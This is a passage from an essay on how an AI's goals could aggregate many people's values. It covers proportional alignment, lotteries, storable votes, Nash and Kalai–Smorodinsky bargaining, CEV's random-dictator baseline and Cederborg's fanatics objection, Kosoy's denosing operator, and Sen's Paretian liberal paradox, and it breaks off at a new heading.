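In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make a model give each answer in proportion to the share of the population that favours it, without knowing who belongs to which group. NLHF, or Nash learning from human feedback, is a newer method that trains a model to give a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. But if 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, both NLHF and fully sharpened RLHF give that answer every time.

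Kim and colleagues assume that each person has a complete ranking of the possible answers, but that the developer sees only pooled comparisons between answers. They want to find each answer's *population share*, the fraction of people who rank it first. Comparisons alone can't determine these shares. If half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits 50–50. Every comparison also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B, but B is then the first choice of half the population instead of nobody.

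The comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so its population share can't be larger than its vote in its worst head-to-head comparison. If an answer gets only 30 per cent against its strongest rival, at most 30 per cent of people can have it as their favourite. The method works out this limit, u, for every answer and then gives each answer with a probability of

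u / (the sum of all the u's).

With two answers and a 75–25 split, the limits are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model gives the answers in those proportions. In the three-way tie, each limit is 0.5 and the model gives each answer a third of the time. A group making up half the population then receives two thirds of its fair share, and an answer that may be nobody's favourite is given as often as the others.

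Kim and colleagues prove that their method meets four conditions. Two are standard in social choice theory: moving an answer up people's rankings never makes it less likely, and the method favours an answer that everyone prefers to another. The other two are new:

- *Population-proportional alignment*: every answer's probability is at least some positive fraction of its population share. The fraction can vary with the rankings, and a fraction of 1 would be exact proportionality.
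- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group that misreports its rankings can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size. The guaranteed limit is halfway between its population share and 100 per cent.

That last limit is loose, since it would let a quarter of the population reach 62.5 per cent, but it is often much tighter in particular cases. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can satisfy both their proportionality condition and the Condorcet criterion. The two conflict whenever one answer beats all the others and some people prefer a different one. They therefore include an adjustable setting that moves the method gradually from proportional answers to the majority's favourite.

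They tested it first on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, then by training a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The table compares the most proportional setting with standard methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common variant of RLHF that skips the separate scoring step. The win rate is how often people would prefer the trained system's output to a baseline, which was a random film in the first test and the untrained model in the others. The last column shows how much of its fair share the worst-served group received.

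| Test | Method | Win rate | Fair share received by worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 49% |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0% |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 13% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
| Style of answer | DPO | 85% | 38% |
| Style of answer | Proportional | 84% | 50% |

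The film test shows the trade-off most clearly. RLHF recommended films that most people liked but gave some groups nothing. The proportional method gave every group roughly half of its due or more, but pleased people less often on average. It also gave groups much less to gain from misreporting their tastes. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under one setting of the proportional method.

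The language-model results are weaker. The colour preferences came from 1,000 simulated people, and even the proportional setting gave the worst-served group only 9 per cent of its fair share. For expertise and style, another AI model supplied the comparisons, and the difference for expertise is tiny. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is a fifth with ten answers. The method also counts only first choices, so a group whose favourite is rare gains nothing from having an acceptable second choice.

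Developers could instead train several models and divide them among the population's views. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to reduce many people's rankings to a few representative ones. They prove that a group that agrees on its top options can always be given its proportional number of places, rounded down. In a population of 100, four representative rankings would guarantee such a group of 25 one place, but three would guarantee it none, and a group of 5 would need twenty. However, the representative rankings cannot always match the population's split on every pair of options.

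### Lotteries, stored votes and shared budgets

The simplest proportional rule is *random dictatorship*, the formal name for drawing one name from a hat. In the example, the 25 have a 25 per cent chance of keeping their custom and sending all 100 distant units to purpose B. Each of them can expect to gain 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 points, rather than lose 10 under majority rule. Each of the 75 can expect 74.75 points instead of 100.

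Nobody gains by lying in this lottery, because a person's answer matters only if that person is drawn. Gibbard, who studied such rules in the 1970s, nevertheless found this one unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues report a similar doubt from Zeckhauser about using one person's preferences for "momentous social decisions". Using a single draw to decide permanently what a powerful AI does would be an extreme case. Chance matters much less if the society draws separately for each distant unit. Purpose B would then get 25 units on average and usually between 16 and 34. The lottery has different effects when it is the fallback in a negotiation.

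Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people care. It bans the custom three times out of four, for an expected loss of about 206 points, while adding up strengths would lose only 75. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule can do arbitrarily badly when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans mildly against it. They didn't find this pattern in their data on kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving cars, where random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare. That is reassuring for those uses, but a dispute over a minority's religion looks much more like the case in the proof.

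*Storable votes*, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let people show how strongly they feel without stating it in points. Everyone gets one vote per decision but may save votes and spend several on the same question. Suppose the society faces four decisions, including the one about the custom. If the 25 spend all their votes on the custom and the 75 cast one vote each, the 25 win by 100 votes to 75. With T decisions, a minority that is a share a of the population beats a majority that spreads its votes evenly if T is greater than (1 − a)/a. This is the same threshold as before, with the number of decisions in place of the strength of feeling.

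The 75 could defend the ban by casting two votes each, but would then have fewer left for the things they care about more. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested this in laboratory experiments (*Minorities and Storable Votes*, 2008). The minority won some of the time, mainly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, and total payoffs fell only slightly or rose. A majority determined to win one particular vote can still do so.

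The closest equivalent for money is the *method of equal shares*, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron developed for participatory budgeting. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, and the usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their own shares. At each step, it picks the affordable project that costs its supporters the least per person.

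Suppose the 100 distant units are the budget, each person's share is 1 unit, and every project costs 5. The usual method funds 20 projects for purpose A. Under equal shares, the 75 can pay for 15 projects and the 25 for 5. The total falls from 7,500 points to 6,250, which a defender of adding up would count as a loss. The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023, and Pournaras and colleagues found that it funded more projects from the same budget than the usual method would have, and represented the city's areas and its residents' preferences more widely.

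### Questions that cannot be divided

Equal shares works because 100 units can be divided into 75 and 25. If purpose B needed one reserve costing 30 units, the minority's 25 units wouldn't cover it, even if the budget were divided fairly. A ban on a custom is even harder to divide. The society could allow the custom in a quarter of the country, or on one holy day in four, but that does little for a faith that requires it on every holy day. In the example, it wouldn't satisfy the majority either, because each of the 75 people in the majority loses a full point if anybody practises the custom at all.

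The dispute about animals is easier to divide. Closing a quarter of the cruel farms would spare roughly a quarter of the animals, and people who object to the farms would count that as progress, even if they thought it far too little.

A lottery can divide the chance of a ban, but somebody still has to live with the result. If the society drew again every year, the custom would have less than a one in a million chance of going ten years without a ban. The 25 also hold only a quarter of the influence over their own custom, while the rest belongs to people whom the custom affects only because they dislike it. Each of the 25 would gladly give up several of their distant units to keep the custom, and two extra units would more than compensate each of the 75 for putting up with it, but they can't make this trade under a rule that divides each question separately.

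## The case for bargaining among everyone's values

Bargaining lets the 25 trade distant units for their custom, because the society settles both questions together. Bargaining appeals to a minority mainly because each group can use more of its limited influence on what it cares about most and give way on the rest.

The same kind of trade could protect animals. Suppose the distant units are already divided, with 75 going to the 75 people who favor purpose A and 25 to the 25 who favor purpose B, and the larger group keeps animals in cruel conditions. If the larger group closed its farms, each of its members would lose 1 point and each member of the smaller group would gain 10. Each unit the smaller group hands over in return takes 1 point from each of its own members and gives 1 point to each member of the larger group. All 100 people are therefore better off if the smaller group hands over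 more than 1 and fewer than 10 units.

Even a single objector could get the farms closed by bargaining. If 99 people wanted to keep the farms and one objected, a 99–1 division would leave the objector with one unit, just enough to compensate the other 99. Adding up everyone's points would have kept the farms open. But this example favours bargaining, because a unit spent on purpose A benefits all 99 at once. An objector who had to pay 99 people separately would quickly run out of money.

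In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky's optimism about animals rests on the same idea, that a few people who strongly oppose cruelty should prevail over a mostly indifferent humanity.

### A parliament of delegates

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. Bostrom imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Delegates can use much of their influence on a decision that matters greatly under their theory and concede others. Yudkowsky suggested using the same procedure for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories.

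The delegates have to negotiate as if one participant, drawn by lot, will decide everything, although the lottery won't take place. This disagreement point is called a *random-dictator baseline*. It gives even a solid majority a reason to bargain, because a group of 1 per cent appears to have a 1 per cent chance of deciding everything, and the other 99 per cent will make concessions to avoid that.

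Toby Newberry and Toby Ord wrote up Bostrom's idea more fully in 2021. In one of their versions, the parliament votes on each decision separately, but the results can rank A over B, B over C and C over A, as in Condorcet's example. Cederborg therefore discusses a version with a single vote, which in effect decides what kind of AI will take over from the parliament.

### Why the lottery rewards people who want to hurt others

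In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. If their delegates vote for this punishment, the other delegates have to treat it as a possible outcome. The other delegates can only change the fanatics' delegates' votes by offering something they want, such as a lesser punishment for all the heretics.

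The lesser punishment can still be horrific. The heretics' delegates will accept it as long as they think a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse, and a very capable AI could probably devise a maximum worse than almost anything. The more harm a group wants to do, the more the others will concede to stop it, so a group that only wants everyone else to suffer a minor inconvenience gets very little.

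Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. His example has 1 per cent of the population wanting to create a hell for everyone else. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent and getting nothing is worth 0, this hell is worth −100. The random-dictator baseline is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of them. Getting nothing is better than that, so they would surrender all the resources in the future to avoid the lottery.

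The same calculation gives the size of group that can do this. Let f be the share of the population that wants to create the hell, and let k be how bad the hell is compared with how good the best outcome is. The baseline is worth (1 − f) − f × k to everyone else, which is below zero when

f > 1 / (1 + k).

| Badness of the hell (k) | Share needed to demand everything | Number of people out of 8 billion |
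|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 9 | 10% | 800 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

Smaller groups can still demand far more than their share. If the other participants value each unit of resources equally, they would give up as much as a fraction f × (1 + k) of the future's resources to avoid the lottery. With k at 100, a group making up one in a thousand people could demand about 10 per cent of those resources.

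A lot depends on the size of k, which is limited if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. Humans can probably suffer much more intensely than they can feel pleasure, but a future population of artificial minds might not have this asymmetry. If k were close to 1, only about half the population could demand everything. Cederborg expects k to be extremely large, because the AI would use all its ingenuity to find what each person would most hate. The value of k is hard to estimate, but it would be reckless to build an AI whose safety depended on k being small.

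Bostrom's original use of the parliament mostly avoids the problem. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg points out that it would be strange for someone to find two moral theories plausible if one required hurting the other. But he thinks it is certain that, among billions of people, many will want to hurt others.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, couldn't be trusted to implement CEV. But Cederborg notes that removing the lottery and changing nothing else would again let any solid majority do whatever it likes to everyone else, which was the original problem.

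### Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off

One way to keep the lottery is to limit what the winner can choose. Davidad, whose *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* presents a research plan called Safeguarded AI, proposed that the random dictator should be able to choose only among *Pareto improvements*. These are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, compared here with a world that has no superintelligent AI. The fanatics couldn't choose hell, because it would make the heretics worse off. In Yudkowsky's example, the baseline would then be worth at least 0.99 to everyone else, and the 1 per cent could no longer demand all the resources by threatening hell.

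Cederborg replies that no such improvements exist for a large population, because whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, at least one person will regard the result as worse than having no AI. For example, one person may believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish a certain heretic, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without AI. The heretic objects to being punished. Every option makes one of them worse off, so there is no improvement for the dictator to choose.

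This argument seems too hasty about most fanatics. Suppose an AI can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and loses a point for each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets 11, he gains 2 points overall, and everyone is better off. Fanatics and the people they consider heretics already trade with each other in ordinary life. The fanatic's view could also change if he knew more and thought for longer.

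Cederborg's argument needs only one person whom nothing would compensate and whose view survives that reflection. In a population of 8 billion, this doesn't seem unlikely. Even if there were no such person, the rule would favour people who are almost impossible to satisfy, because everyone else would have to meet their terms to do anything at all. Those terms might include harsh treatment of people they disapprove of, as long as it was slightly better for those people than a world without the AI.

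Considering only what happens in each person's own life would remove the fanatic's veto, but it would also ignore people's objections to cruel farms. Any simple filter on nosy preferences would have the same problem.

### Two ways to divide the gains

A bargaining procedure also needs a rule for choosing among the deals that everyone would accept. Economists' two best-known rules are both based on how much each person gains over the disagreement point. Neither requires comparing one person's points with another's, so nobody can get a better deal just by claiming to care more about everything.

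*Nash's solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, picks the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains. Suppose nobody gets any of the 100 distant units if talks fail, so that the disagreement point is zero for everyone, and ignore the custom for now. If purpose A gets x units, the product is

x^75 × (100 − x)^25.

This product is largest when x is 75, so A gets 75 units and B gets 25. Adding up points gave the same division when each person's gain grew with the logarithm of the units, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

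Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Everyone's largest possible gain here is 100, so the solution gives 50 units to each purpose. The number of people on each side doesn't matter, so the split would still be 50–50 if 99 people favoured A and one favoured B.

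That is very generous to a minority of one, and it's hard to see why the other 99 should agree to it. It also gives large groups a reason to pretend to be several small ones. If the 75 claimed to want three incompatible versions of A, each of the four purposes would get 25 units, and the versions of A would get 75 in total.

The argument for Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is much stronger when many people dislike one person. Suppose a million people would each slightly enjoy seeing a celebrity suffer. Making his life barely better than death would add a ten-thousandth to the value of each of their lives. If death is the disagreement point, Nash's solution leaves him with about 1 per cent of the value of a good life, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's leaves him with about 99.99 per cent. Nash's solution leaves him so little because it maximises a product in which a million tiny gains outweigh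 his loss.

### The example with different fallbacks

Adding the custom back in shows how much the disagreement point matters. The table gives the result of each solution for three fallbacks.

| If the groups fail to agree | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| The custom continues and nobody uses the distant units | Custom continues; 75 units to A, 25 to B | Custom continues; 50 units to A, 50 to B |
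| One person, drawn by lot, decides everything | Custom continues; about 81 to A, 19 to B | Custom continues; about 79 to A, 21 to B |
| The majority decides everything | Ban; 100 to A, 0 to B | Ban; 100 to A, 0 to B |

The lottery is worth 74.75 points to each of the 75 and 17.5 to each of the 25, as before. Letting the custom continue spares the 25 a large loss and causes the 75 only a small one, so a member of each group have 6.75 more points to share between them than under the lottery. Both groups gain from the deal. But the 25 must now give something up to keep a custom that they could have kept under the first fallback without giving up anything, because they could lose it in the lottery. If the majority decides when talks fail, the 25 have nothing to offer.

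These solutions also limit what Yudkowsky's 1 per cent could get from a random-dictator baseline. A bargaining rule wouldn't necessarily make the other 99 per cent surrender everything, even though they would be willing to. If the 1 per cent would like owning all the resources as much as creating their hell, Nash's solution gives them only 2 per cent of the resources. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them about half, because it doesn't adjust for how few they are.

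Nash's solution gives much less protection against people who care mainly about the hell. If they value owning everything only a fiftieth as much as creating the hell, they need half the resources just to match their 1 per cent chance of creating it, and they get slightly over half. If they value owning everything less than a hundredth as much, no amount of resources is enough. The others would then have to offer some actual punishment, as happens in Cederborg's thought experiment.

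### Bargaining twice

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a procedure that tries to remove nosy preferences from the bargaining without discarding them altogether. Her disagreement point is that everyone dies, which she considers natural if the alternative to a well-designed AI is a badly designed one that kills everybody. The worst a fanatic can then threaten is death, and nobody has to accept an outcome they consider worse than death.

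Kosoy originally suggested bargaining once from this point. A critic asked what would stop a large bloc from insisting on simulating one hated person to punish him, if only he and a few others objected. Kosoy responded with a two-stage version.

Suppose person i's utility u_i depends on three things:

- x_i, everything that person i experiences
- x_others, everything that the other participants experience
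- y, everything else that people care about but nobody observes directly

Before the first stage, the AI replaces each person's utility with a version in which everyone else's experiences are already ideal from that person's point of view:

D_i u_i(x_i, x_others, y) = the maximum of u_i(x_i, x′, y) over all x′,

where x′ stands for any experiences that the other participants could have. Kosoy calls D_i the "denosing operator". Whatever the others actually experience, person i's adjusted utility stays the same, so person i has no reason to use influence on changing it.

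The participants then bargain using these adjusted utilities, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. This produces a provisional outcome, which may involve chance. The AI calculates how good that outcome would be for each person using their original utility, which includes their nosy preferences. These values become the disagreement point for a second round of bargaining, which uses the original utilities and produces the final outcome.

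In the example, the 75 dislike something that the 25 do and experience, so the first stage removes their objection to the custom. Nobody will experience the distant resources, so preferences about them remain. Under Nash's solution, the first stage lets the custom continue and gives 75 units to A and 25 to B. In the second stage, the 75 could try to trade resources for a ban, but they would give up at most 1 unit and the 25 would want at least 10, so the first result stands.

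If each of the 75 would lose 50 points from the custom instead of 1, the second stage would end in a ban. But the 75 would have to give up 20 of their units in exchange, and each of the 25 would end up 10 points better off than with the custom. The majority's dislike of the custom still counts, but the majority has to use its own resources to act on it.

In a second-stage trade, both sides can also make concessions. Kosoy gives the example of two people who each have a *private utopia*, a domain arranged by an AI to suit one person or a willing group. If each utopia contains something that disgusts the other person but isn't important to its owner, the bargain removes both things.

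The procedure also seems to avoid a weakness of simpler filters on nosy preferences. Animals are not participants, so their suffering is part of y, and the first stage keeps the objections of people who want to close cruel farms. This protection depends entirely on who counts as a participant. Kosoy would include only people alive when the AI starts, so people born later would depend on how much the participants care about them.

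### Preferences to experience someone else's suffering

Person i might want to experience another person's suffering in every detail. If that requires the AI to create a suffering copy of person j, the copy is part of i's own experience, so the denosing operator doesn't exclude it. Person j may be horrified in the second stage, but the first stage has already given i the copy, so j can't stop it if i refuses to trade.

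Treating the copy as a participant causes the opposite problem. Someone who wanted to experience Hitler suffering would instead have to experience Hitler getting everything he wanted. Few people would feel sorry for this person, but the procedure would be giving them the reverse of what they asked for.

Kosoy hoped that a future version of her mathematical theory of agents could rule out any preference that depends on running another participant's mind. Almost any experience would then count as satisfying a wish to see participant j suffer. She admitted that it wasn't clear this would work, because the theory had a larger unsolved problem. Her critic also doubted that it could exclude indirect requests, such as wanting to see someone suffer when there is strong evidence that the person is really j. A rule strict enough to exclude those might also exclude harmless wishes about other people,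 such as wanting to meet a real friend rather than an imitation.

### People who prefer that talks fail

Bargaining needs at least one outcome that every participant prefers to the disagreement point. Some people sincerely believe that a world with no people is better than any world with suffering in it. Such a person would be happy for everyone to die, so the others could offer almost nothing that this person would count as a gain. One such participant could make agreement impossible.

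Kosoy first suggested removing extreme outliers from the bargaining. She later suggested applying to them a stronger version of the denosing operator, which also assumes that y is ideal. The outliers would then bargain only over their own experiences in the first stage and couldn't block a deal because of anything else in the universe.

It isn't clear who should get this treatment. If everyone did, nobody would have any preferences left about distant resources or animals. Applying it to anyone willing to let the talks fail might silence altruists who refuse to accept a future with a great deal of suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, if they would truly stick to their position when the alternative was everyone's death. She thought very few such people existed.

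There may be no better option than this exception, but it matters a great deal for protecting minority values. A few people with an unusual moral view lose their influence over the world beyond their own lives because they take that view seriously. The designers also have to decide, outside the bargaining, how extreme a view must be before its holders lose this influence.

### Lying for a better deal

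Everything so far assumes the AI knows what people want. If it has to ask them, they can gain by lying about which deals they would accept. Suppose the 25 claim they would rather see the talks fail than get fewer than 40 of the distant units. Nash's solution gives them those 40 plus a quarter of the remaining 60, so they get 55 units instead of 25. But if the 75 also claim they need at least 70, the two demands add up to 110 and no deal is possible.

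Kosoy proposed giving each person an AI lawyer that would negotiate for them as well as possible. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. But the lawyers would still have a reason to lie to each other.

A critic pointed out that the lawyers would keep exaggerating until the risk of no deal outweighed the benefit of a better one. There would always be some chance of failure, and in Kosoy's proposal failure means that everyone dies. A less terrible fallback wouldn't necessarily help, because the lawyers would fear failure less and lie more, so the talks would fail more often.

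Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested several others. The AI might examine digital copies of people's minds, use perfect lie detectors, or learn from how people behaved before they had any reason to mislead it. She noted that lie detectors might not catch people who deceive themselves, and that the earlier behaviour might not contain enough information. Designers could also build in assumptions about human values that ruled out the most blatant lies. Economists have designed many procedures that reward honesty, but most use money, which she didn't think would be applicable here.

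Better information would stop people from pretending to be fanatics, but Cederborg's real fanatics would still get their concessions under a random-dictator baseline.

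## The case for individual rights against the group's preferences

Majority voting, adding up gains, and most forms of bargaining all count the 75's dislike of the custom. Defenders of individual rights think the 75 should have no say over the custom, or at least none without the consent of the 25, however many they are and however strongly they feel.

The case for individual rights conflicts with a prominent approach in AI research that defines human values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and questions this approach. Under it, a woman's wish to pray and her neighbour's wish that she stop are the same kind of data. A defender of rights has to explain why an AI should treat the two wishes differently.

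### Preferences that should not count

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of preference. A *personal preference* is about the goods and opportunities a person enjoys himself, while an *external preference* is about what other people get. External preferences include nosy ones, but also kind ones, such as the hope that a stranger's child wins a scholarship.

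Dworkin imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes, and others prefer it because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts these preferences, each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting. The theatregoers' chances of getting a theatre then depend partly on what their neighbours think of them.

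A ballot doesn't show whether a vote reflects what the voter wants for themselves or what they want for other people, which Dworkin called an external preference. He therefore wanted rights to protect people in areas where external preferences would probably decide the result, such as sexual conduct. Such rights might be unnecessary if an AI could read people's motives, because it could remove the external preferences and count the rest.

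The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that counting the admirer's vote isn't double counting. The swimmer has one vote and his admirer has another, and ignoring the admirer's vote would fail to treat people as equals.

A more practical objection is that Dworkin's filter also excludes the preferences of altruists and moral reformers, such as the 25 when they want cruel farms closed. Dworkin's defenders can answer that reformers' preferences are unnecessary if the victims' own preferences count. The filter would have excluded a free person's opposition to slavery as an external preference, but a fair count would have included the enslaved people's own preferences. This is a good answer for human victims, but it doesn't protect the pigs on those farms if only human preferences are counted.

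Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, proposed a narrower filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He would exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that a utilitarian helps people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person is no reason to help him hurt another. This filter removes the influence of a majority that would simply enjoy hurting the minority, but not that of reformers. The objection of the 75 therefore still counts if it comes from sincere disgust at the custom, or fear for the souls of the people who practise it, rather than from malice towards the 25.

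It can also be hard to tell which preferences are malicious. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he mainly wants other people to have the correct morality. When he learns that most people would still eat meat after full reflection, he wants them punished. Cederborg thinks nobody could tell the two activists apart in a political debate. An AI that predicted their considered wishes might distinguish them, but its designers would still have to decide that Jeff's wish is malicious, even though Jeff would consider the punishment just.

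### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. You should be free to choose the colour of your own walls, for example, or to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to want a say. Sen then proved that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with a much weaker principle than majority rule. He used three conditions:

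- *Unrestricted domain*: the aggregation rule has to work whatever preferences people have.
- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have a pair of options that they alone decide between, so society ranks those two options as that person does.

He also required that society's ranking never go round in a circle, since every option would then lose to another.

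In Amartya Sen's example, two people might read the one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Econlib calls them Mr Prude and Mr Lewd.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather Prude had to.

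Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business, so society has to rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society has to rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is now a circle:

Lewd reads it > nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it.

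A circle can also arise when the two private choices don't involve the same book. Suppose Ann decides between options p and q, and Bob decides between r and s. From best to worst, Ann ranks the four options s, p, q, r, and Bob ranks them q, r, s, p. Ann's right puts p above q, and Bob's puts r above s. Both of them prefer q to r and s to p, so the ranking runs from p to q to r to s and back to p.

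As *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) explains, the proof shows that a procedure meeting the standard technical conditions will violate either the Pareto principle or somebody's rights in some possible situations. It doesn't show that liberty always conflicts with what everyone wants. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and there would be no conflict.

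Assuming that people aren't nosy is a risky way to protect a minority. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, you aren't free if others leave you alone only because they happen to want to. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of Sen's paradox in this account and argues that a republican can't easily escape it by restricting which preferences people may have.

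The paradox also affects bargaining. Nash's solution never chooses an outcome if everyone would prefer another available one, so in cases like this it must override somebody's right, unless people can waive their rights.

### Giving up a right

According to Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 to give each person an *alienable* right, meaning one that its holder can give up. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude would rather read it himself, so Gibbard's rule treats his right as waived. Society then ranks Prude reading the book first, Lewd reading it second and nobody reading it last, so the ranking is no longer circular.

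But Prude may never have agreed to this. He might think his reading isn't something to bargain over, even if he would like the result. An AI that predicts preferences could easily calculate that someone would gain from giving up a right, and then mistakenly act as if he had given it up.

A real agreement has to be enforced. The Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that the state would have to enforce the two men's deal as a contract. If Lewd picks up a copy the following week, the state will order him to pay Prude a penalty, imprison him if he refuses and eventually kill him if he keeps resisting. That force is out of proportion to reading a book. A powerful AI could enforce the deal without violence by making sure Lewd never found a copy, but he would still lose the freedom to read it, perhaps permanently. Katz's *Responsibility and Consent* (2009) finds a more general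 tension between libertarians' beliefs about rights and their beliefs about when consent is binding.

*The Distribution of Rights in Society* also finds Gibbard's solution unsatisfactory in some respects. It proposes other ways to weaken rights but concedes that these alternatives have deficiencies too. Economists were still arguing about the problem in 1996, according to the historical review *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023).

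Sen preferred to weaken the Pareto principle. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), he pointed out that people can have a preference without wanting society to act on it. Lewd might want Prude to read the book but also think that what Prude reads is none of his business. If Lewd asks society to ignore that preference, the preferences that count are no longer unanimous that Prude should read it, so Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't. An AI could ask people which of their preferences they want it to count, and this might remove many casual dislikes. But people who think the custom is evil would probably want their objection to count.

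Robert Nozick removed rights from the social ranking of outcomes. People exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain possible. Ungureanu argues that this solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. The solution is still a fairly clear design for an AI, which would never put the minority's custom to a vote.

### Dave and his knuckles

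In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg argues that limiting what an AI may do to people isn't enough if the AI wants to hurt them. He is discussing *membranes*, proposed formal boundaries that would protect each person from others. He thinks the membrane around a man called Steve must also cover which preferences an AI adopts about him, because an AI that wanted to hurt Steve but wasn't allowed to touch him could still destroy whatever he cared about.

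He therefore wants each person to have meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about that person. He argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that no AI that does what a group wants can meet this requirement.

His proof uses the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Billions of other people want him to stop liking it. Everyone feels equally strongly about this, agrees about everything else, including how much each person should get, and has no views about autonomy. The AI could change Dave without side effects, and nobody would regard the change as violating his rights.

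An AI must either leave Dave alone, which isn't what this group wants, or change him, which means acting on a preference about him that he couldn't influence. So no AI can both do what a group wants and give everyone this kind of influence.

Nobody in the story hates Dave, and the others might have only a very mild preference for changing him. Dave might also be perfectly happy after the change, so an AI that checked only people's final satisfaction would find nobody dissatisfied.

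With an AI that follows the group, Dave would be safe only as long as the others wanted him to be, even if real people value autonomy and would probably leave him alone. Cederborg accepts that the two kinds of AI can sometimes behave identically. If everyone cared only about cheesecake, an AI that followed the group would act just like one built to maximise cheesecake, but the two designs would still be different.

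Cederborg also compares groups and their members to people and their cells. Suppose Gregg wants to become a digital mind and doesn't want his old cells kept alive. If an AI understands him correctly and does what he wants, all his cells die. Similarly, an AI can correctly do what a group wants and still harm the people in it. The comparison is a bit misleading, because a group's decision depends on what its members want, while Gregg's wishes aren't a summary of what his cells want. Many aggregation rules will therefore give most people fairly good outcomes, though this doesn't help people outside that majority, such as Dave.

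Cederborg's argument also depends on a strict definition of doing what a group wants, so it rules out only unlimited collective choice. Designers could build an AI that follows the group on most questions but lets Dave decide about his own personality. Cederborg wouldn't call that an AI that does what the group wants, but it might be what its designers wanted. Kosoy's two-stage bargaining seems to protect Dave too, because its first stage ignores other people's preferences about his experiences and its second stage can't leave him worse off than the first.

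### A rule based on welfare or approval

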